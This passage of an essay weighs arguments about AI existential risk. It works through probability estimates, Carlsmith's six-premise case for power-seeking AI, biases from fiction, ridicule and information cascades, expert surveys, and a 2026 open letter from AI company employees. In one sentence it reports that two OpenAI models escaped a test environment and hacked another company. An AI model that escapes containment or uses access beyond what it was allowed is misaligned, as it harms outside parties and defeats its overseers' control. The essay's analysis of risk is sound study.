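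If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of how often arguments are wrong. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly rounding or copying mistakes that needn't change a paper's conclusion. Arguments about future AI systems probably fail more often than any of these, since nobody can check them by redoing the calculations.

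When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have to work with rough expert judgement. This holds even if, as a reader might object, nobody can put a number on the soundness of an argument about AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection by recalling the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Rough numbers are also good enough here because we use the formula mainly to see which of the unknowns matters most.

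### How distrust gives 60%

The LessWrong author who invented Bob and Alice applied this kind of discount to Yudkowsky's model of AI progress, and so went from a 99% chance of catastrophe to about 60%. Of that 60%, 20 percentage points come from the model being right and 40 from catastrophes that happen for some other reason. To get those 40 points, the author must think that a catastrophe has a 50% chance even if Yudkowsky is wrong:

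0.99 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 ≈ 0.60

Two-thirds of the estimate therefore has nothing to do with Yudkowsky's model.

The 50% matters more than the author's other guess. Someone who agrees about the model but puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1% if the model is wrong gets a total of 20.6%. One commenter explained that Yudkowsky would disagree because he thinks people who are wrong about how intelligence works will very probably find the problem harder than they expected. The commenter didn't find this decisive, because there are several ways to analyse the risk and only one makes disaster nearly certain. Their disagreement is about whether AI is safe or dangerous by default, and the fact that theories fail doesn't settle that.

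Even if Bob assumes that every other route to catastrophe has zero probability, a little trust in Yudkowsky's model still leaves a substantial risk.

| Chance that the model is right | Risk of catastrophe if there are no other routes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8% |
| 5% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| one in a million | about one in a million |

If Bob is 95% sure that the model is wrong, he is still left with a risk of about 5%. For the risk to be one in a million, he has to be 99.9999% sure. He can't be that sure just because good theories are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since they would have to fail 999,999 times in a million to justify that confidence.

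A sceptic can fairly ask where the 5% comes from. Anyone can invent a model in which doom is nearly certain, and most such models deserve no trust. Thirty incompatible models can't each get 5%, because the total would be 150%. Somebody who thinks Yudkowsky's model is as silly as demon summoning can put the chance that it is right at one in a billion without breaking any rule of probability. But that person is claiming that this theory is terrible, rather than that persuasive theories often fail, and should be able to explain what is wrong with it. Bob can't make that claim, because he grants in the post that Alice's technical theories are very good.

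Distrusting an argument lowers very high estimates of risk for the same reason that it raises very low ones. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance even when Yudkowsky's model is wrong, anyone who puts the overall chance above 95% must be at least 92% sure that the model is right. Few theories about technology that doesn't exist yet deserve that much confidence. Estimates in the middle of the range change much less. According to Ord and colleagues, a small chance of error that doubles a risk of 0.001% might raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

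### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

The same formula applies to a sceptic who has an argument that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

The total is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

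The sceptic will probably dispute the 5%, which stands for what they would believe if they had never thought of the argument. This brings back the question of priors. At 0.1% instead of 5%, the total falls to about 1 in 91,000. To keep the total below two in a million, the sceptic would have to think that catastrophe had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance even if the argument failed. They would then have been very confident before they had the argument, and their low total would come mostly from that prior.

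Physicists have faced this problem in practice. Before the American particle collider RHIC opened, some people feared it might produce a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. An influential calculation put the risk below two in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

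Ord and colleagues think one of the safety arguments for the collider was flawed. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was not sufficient evidence of safety, because even in a dangerous universe, observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and got a limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, so finding the flaw didn't make the danger look any greater. Their correction also closely resembles the anthropic shadow argument, which Thomas thinks is a mistake. If he is right, the original safety argument may have been better than the criticism of it.

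The Large Hadron Collider in Geneva raised worries about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities of disaster below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure directly. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality contained a serious error, and such an error left only a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall chance would be 1 in 10 million.

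That may still be far too high, because most things are safe even when the proof of their safety is faulty. A mistake in a proof that it is safe to drop a pencil doesn't make the pencil a threat to the planet. Ord and colleagues reply to a similar objection that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Alice has proposed a way for AI to cause one, so a sceptic who wants to treat AI like the pencil has to show that her proposal is no more plausible than a dropped pencil destroying the world.

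A sceptic can also justify a low estimate of the risk by finding several independent arguments, each covering cases where the others fail. Mangano and a colleague argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Suppose three arguments that AI is safe each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if all three are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three arguments fail is one in a million, which adds only 1 in 20 million to the total risk. But a 0.1% chance that the same mistake undermines all three would add about 1 in 20,000. The most popular reassurances share the assumption that people will recognise the danger in time to switch off a dangerous system,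 refuse to build it or pass laws against it.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall probability is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Multiplying the premises

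Bob can also object to the length of Alice's argument. Each step is another chance to be wrong, and a story with many uncertain steps is usually less likely than it feels. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, splits one version of the case into six premises about the period up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, so readers can see how much the added steps lower the overall probability.

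| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
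| Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six probabilities is at least 40%, but their product is only about 5%. This is the strongest point in favor of Bob's objection, because a reader who found every step of the story plausible might have concluded that the whole story was more likely than not.

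But it doesn't bring Bob close to a negligible risk. Carlsmith got about 1% when he used low estimates for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones. He said his central figure also moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and asked readers to treat all the numbers as very tentative. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Before multiplying probabilities, it helps to check which parts of an argument are really steps. Much of a typical essay on AI risk consists of explanations, examples and replies to misunderstandings, and the conclusion can still hold if some of these are wrong. But a short argument isn't more reliable merely because its author has left premises out. "We don't know how to give AI systems the right values, so they will kill us" is only one sentence, but it relies on nearly everything in Carlsmith's table.

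Multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6%, but the true probability of all six is about 27%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second step should rise from 50% to 82%. Once the second has happened too, the chance of the third should rise to 89%. Carlsmith's numbers are supposed to include such adjustments, but he acknowledges that he may not have adjusted enough.

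Sceptics also have to account for dependence between the steps of an argument. In *The bullseye framework*, a computational physicist argues that extinction needs an AI system that both wants to defeat humanity and is able to, and that few systems will ever be able to. He allows that the two may be correlated, because a weak system might realise that it would lose and so not want to try. If one system in twenty is capable and one in twenty has the motive, 1 in 400 would have both if the two were independent. If 40% of the capable systems have the motive, 1 in 50 would have both. Dependence can also lower the risk. He expects weaker systems to rebel too early and fail, which would frighten people into better monitoring and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

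Carlsmith's six premises describe only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, summarising the report for the Alignment Newsletter, called its 5% estimate a lower bound for this reason. His own numbers for the six premises gave 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post about the report, objected that Carlsmith treated the probability of his six-premise scenario as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. According to another comment there, a narrow definition can make a risk look smaller by moving part of it into a different category. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. He leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power.

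*AN #80*, another issue of the newsletter, describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from optimism and lists "saving throws", or ways the argument for doom might fail. Perhaps there is no real problem, or a little effort will fix it, or people will agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to avoid disaster. If three independent saving throws each had a 50% chance of success, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%, although they may be correlated.

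Most people hesitate to say that anything uncertain is 99% likely. If they never go above 90%, they can't give a claim split into 20 stages more than about 12%, however good the evidence is. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by rewriting his six-premise argument with three premises, which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was about 5%, as before, but he doubted that this proved much, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

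The same trick can produce alarming numbers. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing may bias everyone towards low estimates, because it focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, the optimist has to defend the long chain of steps. If reaching such a state takes five achievements with an 80% chance each, the chance of safety is only 33%.

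Combining all the steps of an argument into one can hide assumptions that must all hold. It seems best to estimate the risk in several ways, including by starting from a safe outcome and asking what it would require, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on how many steps the argument is divided into.

### Expecting to be reassured

Carlsmith has a doubt about his own report similar to Bob's. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He tried to include this doubt in his estimate. In a later essay, he said he had come to give less weight to his gut, which was more sceptical about doom than his explicit reasoning.

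Ben Garfinkel raises a version of this doubt on the Effective Altruism Forum that sceptics should find more useful. People who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperature changes, whereas people who study misaligned AI have loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and a single example of evolution producing human intelligence. Garfinkel thinks it might be reasonable to give a risk of this kind something like a 10% chance when you first hear about it, and to expect that understanding it better would probably make you less worried. People still don't understand the risk from AI clearly, so the worry remains.

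This could explain much of the alarm about AI even if the danger isn't real. But Garfinkel doesn't conclude that the worry is irrational. Suppose that fully understanding the issue has a 90% chance of lowering your estimate of the risk to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. Your estimate today should then be 10%, even though you would probably end up at 1%, because you might end up at 91% instead.

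Garfinkel also notices that people start with very different probabilities of catastrophe. Some people worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI *weren't* going to kill everyone, as though they needed evidence to lower a high probability. Garfinkel starts with a low one and needs arguments to raise it. When the arguments are weak, people mostly stay near where they started, which may be why their estimates differ so much.

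### People with something to gain

Bob also has reason to discount Alice's case because she gains donations or standing if he believes it. But she would also want to persuade him if the danger were real, because her own life would be at stake. She would probably argue for the risk either way, so the fact that she does is little evidence for or against it, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A speaker with a stake in the conclusion can still give a sound argument, and Bob can check the logic without trusting her, but the facts she left out are harder to check. Suppose 20 facts bear on a question, and each has a 60% chance of favouring "yes" if the answer is yes and a 40% chance if the answer is no.

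- If Bob draws five facts at random and all five favour "yes", the likelihood ratio is 1.5^5, or about 7.6.
- If Alice searches all 20 and shows him five that favour "yes", he learns only that there were at least five. This is 99.97% likely if the answer is yes and 95% likely if it is no, so the ratio is about 1.05.
- If Alice searches all 20, wants to show him as many as she can and finds only three, the other 17 must favour "no". The ratio is now about 292 to 1 *against* her claim.

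A weak case can therefore be evidence against the claim it supports, as the LessWrong author suggests. But this is true only if Alice is competent, has looked thoroughly, and would have used better arguments if she had found any. A weak newspaper column about killer robots meets none of these conditions. Bob should take the best case he can find, such as Carlsmith's report, and ask whether it is weaker than he would expect from a capable person who had spent months studying a real danger.

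The discount applies equally to people who gain when others dismiss the risk. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and LeCun was working for Meta when he called the danger preposterous. Their jobs don't make them wrong, and both gave reasons that anyone can examine. But someone who discounts Alice because she wants donations, and doesn't discount an investor who wants his companies left alone, is also making a one-sided selection.

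Motives are also easy to find for almost any opinion. The LessWrong author mentions computer scientist Timnit Gebru's theory that fear of AI benefits the companies building it by encouraging investment to keep ahead of the competition. But the same companies would benefit from calm if fear led to strict regulation. Executives can be accused of protecting their profits whether they warn about AI or dismiss the warnings, so the accusation does little to show who is right.

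Ord and colleagues worry about a less deliberate form of the same bias, in which people who model poorly understood risks tend to reach the answer they hoped for, whether they are advocates who want a technology to be safe or protesters who want it to be dangerous. The researchers suggest having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can and another try to show that there is a danger, with the two criticising each other over several rounds. Bob can do something similar on his own by reading the best sceptic he can find alongside the best pessimist and noting which objections each leaves unanswered.

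## What science fiction, ridicule and agreement are evidence of

Few people will ever read the best arguments both for and against the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most judge the idea by what they have seen: it appears in films, people laugh at it, and nobody around them seems worried. These observations are evidence of a sort, but how much they are worth depends on how often we would see the same things if the danger were real.

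### How ideas from fiction reach us

In *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, Bob accepts that science fiction predicts the future fairly well, but he distrusts the ideas he knows from it because a bad idea seldom reaches him unless it makes a good story.

Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future and 10% of them are true. Writers have put 20% of the ideas into fiction without regard to truth, so fiction contains 20% of the true ideas and 20% of the false ones. Bob hears of an idea only if it is true or appears in fiction.

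| | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Which ones Bob hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fiction | 20 | 180 | all 200 |
| Not in fiction | 80 | 720 | only the 80 good ones |

Of the 280 ideas Bob hears of, 100 (about 36%) are good. If he learns that an idea comes from fiction, the chance that it is good falls to 10%. If he learns that it doesn't, the chance rises to 100%. Bob is therefore right that fiction and badness are correlated among the ideas he knows, even though they are unrelated among ideas in general. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It arises whenever either of two unrelated properties is enough to get something into a sample.

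But 10% is also the share of good ideas among all 1,000. When Bob first hears of an idea, he should put its chance of being good above 10%, because being good is one of the two ways an idea can reach him. Once he learns that it was in a film, he has another explanation for having heard of it, and he should go back down to 10%. He has no reason to go lower, because 10% is the chance for an idea picked at random. If a sceptic starts with a low prior for AI catastrophe and never raised it because of the idea's fame, the films give him no reason to lower it.

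The result holds even if the filter is imperfect. If 5% of the bad ideas outside fiction also reach Bob, he hears 36 of them, and only 69% of the ideas he knows from outside fiction are good. The share for ideas from fiction is still 10%.

This argument depends on writers being indifferent to truth, as a commenter on the post pointed out. If writers instead used 30% of the bad ideas and only 10% of the good ones, 10 of the 280 ideas in fiction would be good. That is 3.6%, compared with 10% of all ideas, so an idea's appearance in fiction would be evidence against it.

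Nobody seems to have measured the real ratio, and doing so would be hard because engineers read science fiction and try to build what is in it. The commenter's examples are tablet computers, which worked, and jetpacks and flying cars, which were too impractical. He also thinks that stories about AI mostly borrow from human history, with machines standing in for the oppressed or their oppressors. If so, the films are a poor guide to how a real AI would behave, and anyone who worries about AI because of them should worry less. Many serious dangers also sound like films, and *Nathan Robinson’s Primary Argument Against AI Risk* mentions nuclear war and global warming of more than five degrees.

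Bob's argument changes if he heard the idea from researchers. Suppose researchers tell him about half of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, whether or not a novelist wrote about them first. He hears 50 good ideas and 45 bad ones, so about 53% are good. Of the ideas that also appear in fiction, he hears 10 good ones and 9 bad ones, which is again about 53%. The science fiction label now makes no difference, because he didn't get the idea from the film.

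A sceptic can reply that films may influence researchers too. If researchers pass on 20% of the bad ideas in fiction because they like the stories, Bob hears 10 good fictional ideas and 36 bad ones, and the share of good ones drops to 22%. This suspicion is reasonable, but the researchers' stated reasons are mostly about how goals work and how companies train AI systems, and people can check those reasons without knowing which films the researchers have seen.

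The same reasoning applies to Bob's complaint that most discussion of AI risk takes place on the internet, which has a "large negativity bias". The post gives no measurement of this bias. But if people share frightening ideas whether or not they are true, seeing one a hundred times is very little evidence that it is true. Bob should then return to his estimate of the risk from before he went online, but go no lower. The bias may not even favour the worriers, since contempt for people who predict doom is also negative and also spreads easily.

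### How much a laugh is worth

Someone who ridicules a warning is telling you that they think it is false. How seriously to take their ridicule depends on how often they would ridicule a true warning.

Suppose that people mock 90% of false warnings and 70% of true ones, since true warnings about new dangers also tend to sound odd. Mockery then has a likelihood ratio of 70/90, or about 0.78. If you thought a warning had a 5% chance of being true, learning that people mocked it would lower that chance to about 3.9%.

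The table assumes that people mock 90% of false warnings and shows how the answer changes with the share of true warnings they mock.

| Share of true warnings mocked | Likelihood ratio of mockery | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 70% | 0.78 | 3.9% |
| 45% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 9% | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1.7% | 0.019 | 0.1% |

Mockery alone should lower the probability that a warning is true from 5% to 0.1% only if people mock true warnings about 50 times less often than false ones. For example, if they mocked nine in ten false warnings, they would have to mock only about one in 58 true ones.

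If mockery is the normal response, its absence is stronger evidence than its presence. In the first example, 10% of false warnings and 30% of true ones go unmocked. A true warning is therefore three times as likely as a false one to go unmocked, so the absence of mockery raises the probability that a warning is true from 5% to about 14%.

How much ridicule counts as evidence also depends on who is laughing. LeCun's laughter should count for more than a late-night comedian's, because he is presumably less likely to laugh at a true warning about AI.

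A sceptic's best answer to these small numbers is that a great many people think the idea is ridiculous. If their judgements were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and just 16 people who mock the idea, with a ratio of 0.78 each, would lower a 5% probability to just under 0.1%. Millions of people have laughed at the idea of an AI apocalypse, so the sceptic has to defend the assumption that their judgements are independent.

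### When a thousand people count as two

Many people can agree for reasons that come from only a few of them. For example, people might take turns saying in public whether a warning is nonsense. Each starts undecided, has one private hint that is right two times in three, and hears what everyone before them said.

1. The first person says whatever their hint suggests.
2. The second person does the same. If their hint conflicts with the first verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose they go with their own hint.
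3. If the first two both said "nonsense", the third person should say it too, even if their own hint suggests that the danger is real, because two hints outweigh one.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "nonsense" in any case, so they learn nothing from it. They are in the same position as the third and say the same thing, and so does everybody after them.

If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

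Economists call this an *information cascade*. Everyone in it reasons sensibly, but the thousandth verdict adds no evidence to the two that started it. With these numbers, the crowd ends up unanimously dismissing a false warning four times in five and a true warning one time in five. Its verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the same as two independent hints, and lowers the probability that the warning is true from 5% to about 1.3%. If the two people who started the cascade got their hints from the same newspaper column, the crowd's verdict is worth only one hint, and the probability falls only to 2.6%.

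Most people who call AI catastrophe ridiculous haven't studied it and have heard others call it ridiculous, so their number is weak evidence of how many reached that view independently. This is true even though real people don't give their verdicts one after another, and some do look into a question for themselves.

Alarm can spread in the same way. If the first two people to speak are frightened, a thousand others who follow them may add no further evidence. Cascades in either direction are fragile, because one person known to have much better information can outweigh the evidence from those two and change the group's mind.

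People in a cascade believe what they say, whereas in *pluralistic ignorance* each person hides their doubts and takes everyone else's calm as a sign that the others have none. A group can therefore seem to hold a view that none of its members believes.

### The smoke-filled room

The standard illustration is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students working alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes, according to a textbook page from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. When three students who knew nothing about the experiment sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even after it had filled the room. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time, according to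 Yudkowsky's post *Bystander Apathy*.

If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in 98% of groups. The actual figure was 38%, so the students were clearly affecting each other. Being in a group also delayed noticing the smoke. Students on their own saw it within about 5 seconds, but in groups the first person took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people keep their eyes on their own work when others are present.

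The students who stayed put said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, and didn't mention being afraid of looking foolish. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

Part of the explanation may be that everyone hoped someone else would take responsibility. Yudkowsky puts more weight on pluralistic ignorance. He applies the experiment to AI, where he thinks people are sitting in the smoke and telling one another that it looks fine. They expect that if the danger were real, something would make it socially safe to react, as a fire alarm does in a building, but he argues that no such alarm will ever sound for advanced AI. If he is right, public calm is almost worthless as evidence, because people would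 be just as calm if the danger were real.

Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers and describes herself as more worried about AI than average, replied to him at length. She accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious. She doesn't accept that it paralyses them until an alarm goes off, and she points out that alarms often fail to work in the way he describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a smoke alarm was ringing as well, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. (The professor who appears in the film told her that the participants were genuine, but his team never wrote up the results.)

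Grace thinks that groups normally deal with danger gradually, with each expression of concern making the next one easier. One person asks whether anybody can smell something, another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Society has often become worried in this way, on ambiguous evidence and without a single decisive event. A few scientists were concerned about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976 and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. A few worried biologists likewise started the discussion that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA.

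She also questions what the experiment proves. The students who sat still were right, since there was no fire, and three people who all doubt that smoke means fire may have better grounds for staying than one person does. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought four others could hear it too. Nobody could see how they reacted, so fear of looking frightened can't easily explain the delay.

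The embarrassment may have little to do with fear in particular. Grace lists dozens of things that feel just as hard to do in front of others, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation. And many people gladly share their fears in public, especially once a fear has become a sign of belonging to a political side, because their own side applauds and they don't care if the other side mocks them.

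Her most useful point for judging AI risk, made almost in passing, is that if shame about looking afraid partly explains why people are relaxed about real dangers, it also partly explains why they are relaxed about imaginary ones. She applies the hypothesis to soil loss, nanotechnology, spiders and the conspiracy theory that Democratic elites drink children's blood. Social pressure keeps people quiet in all these cases, so finding it in the case of AI doesn't tell us whether the danger is real.

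The experiment is therefore a reason to treat other people's calm as weaker evidence of safety, but not as evidence of danger. Grace suggests asking whether you would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among the people you know, and adjusting your view if so. In a circle where everyone expects catastrophe, it is embarrassing to say that it probably won't happen, so the adjustment goes the other way.

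### The doubters who left early

People who worry about AI often say that those who study the arguments tend to come to agree. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this can be true of almost any unusual claim, including a false one.

Suppose that the case for a claim has five steps. Someone who accepts a step goes on to the next, and someone who rejects it loses interest and does something else. If 70% of listeners accept each step, 1,000 people thin out like this:

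| Step | People who hear it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 |

At the end, 168 of the 1,000 people are left, and nearly all of them believe the claim. Of the 240 who heard the whole case, 70% believe it. But if all 1,000 had heard every step and judged each one as they do in the table, only about 17% would have accepted the whole argument.

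The believers have another reason to feel secure. Each doubter left over one step, and 70% of the people who heard that step accepted it. The believers can therefore truthfully say that every objection they have met failed to convince most of the people who heard it, even though 83% of the original audience objected to something.

Agreement among people who know the arguments would look much the same whether the claim were true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The share of listeners who stay for the whole argument is more informative. If 90% of listeners stay at each of five steps when a claim is true, and 70% when it is false, then 59% hear the whole argument for a true claim, compared with 17% for a false one. Unfortunately, nobody records how many people drop out.

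A weak first step can even protect later steps from criticism, because the people most likely to find fault with them have already left. In advance-fee fraud, for example, an implausible opening email drives away sceptical readers, so the fraudster can concentrate on the few who reply. A group can also lose its likely critics this way without intending to deceive anybody.

Trammell's model is simpler than real life. A commenter on the post about Bob and Alice described talking to close friends about AI risk. Short conversations ended with the friends saying they had heard many predictions of doom and none had come true. In longer ones about specific ideas, they came to think AI was potentially dangerous but would never affect them personally. These friends heard more of the case than most people do, and they neither left the discussion nor became believers.

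Sceptics are also a self-selected group. People who find the whole subject silly talk mainly to others who stopped at the first step of the argument, and they all agree that the rest wasn't worth hearing. Neither sceptics nor people who are worried about the risk can use agreement within their own group as evidence. A better sample would be people who were included for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of the risk.

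*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The paper attributes much of the gap to the kind of person who attends such an event, though the wording of the questions differed slightly and AI had advanced a good deal between the surveys.

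### What AI researchers think

That 2023 survey, which Grace ran with colleagues, is among the better evidence about expert opinion. It covered 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom had not gone into the field because they feared extinction. The question about catastrophe had several versions, and 1,321 researchers answered the one with a median of 5%, so at least half of them, about 660 people, gave a chance of 5% or more. That count would hold even if worried researchers were more likely to reply and everyone who ignored the survey would have answered zero.

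Other versions of the question produced somewhat different answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% figure assumes that somebody first builds AI that can outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), so researchers who doubt that this will happen soon could still give a high probability.

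Such results are easy to inflate. *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument* quotes an earlier survey's figure of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction, but later gives 10% as experts' estimate of the risk of AI wiping us out. In that survey, 10% was the figure for outcomes that were merely bad.

Experts were also concerned before the current AI boom. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reported that the experts they polled saw about a one-in-three chance that machines with human-level abilities would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, which includes many outcomes short of extinction. Müller later co-wrote one of the few academic papers that defend the sceptical side, so he is unlikely to have run the poll to promote alarm.

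Well-known individuals differ far more than the survey averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects their published estimates of the chance of "doom", which range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for LeCun. Hinton is at 10% to 20%, Bengio at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others mean a permanent loss of power or a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The list also includes only people who were willing to give a number in public, so it leaves out researchers who find the question meaningless.

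The experts' estimates vary so widely that it is hard to rely on them for an answer. LeCun and Hinton are both experts, so expertise alone is no reason to accept one's figure and ignore the other's. If someone gives 90% weight to LeCun's view, treating his figure as zero, and 10% weight to the view that the risk is 10%, their overall estimate is 1%.

### The letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress "accelerates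 beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of progress.

The letter's timing was convenient and may have been deliberate. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, although some of its senior staff had signed it.

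The letter is weaker evidence about extinction than its list of names might suggest. The employees asked only for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear. CNN's headline wrongly had them calling for a slowdown. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by an enthusiastic supporter, counts this vagueness as a strength, since people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1 in 1,000 could consistently sign it.

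The signatories' personal comments vary accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The Decoder quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as saying he doesn't know what form the tools should take.

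The 1,200 signatures represent fewer than 1,200 independent judgements. The signatories work in the same few offices and read the same papers, and a junior researcher may find it easier to sign once the chief scientist has. People who join AI companies also tend to believe already that AI will be enormously important, but people who think building it is too dangerous tend not to apply, so self-selection skews the group in both directions.

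The letter does supply a public signal of the kind missing from the smoke-filled room. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says he signed because the statement helps "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An employee who had private doubts and took their colleagues' silence for confidence can now read the signatories' names. Grace described something similar, where a few people speak first and make it less embarrassing for the rest.

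### "No serious person believes this"

Many people who call AI risk ridiculous would add that no serious person believes in it. The median researcher in the survey put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so this claim is exaggerated but not absurd if it means that no serious person thinks catastrophe is *more likely than not*, and false if it means that no serious person thinks it is a *real possibility*. The argument from ridiculousness needs the second meaning, because it assumes that nothing else we know distinguishes AI risk from other claims that sound ridiculous. The survey does distinguish it, since no comparable survey of hundreds of specialists supports a claim like the danger of summoning demons.

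If worrying about AI is enough to make someone unserious, the claim that no serious person worries about it is true by definition and is not evidence about the risk. To be informative, the claim needs a test of seriousness that doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the risk, such as published research or responsibility for building the systems. Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki pass either test.

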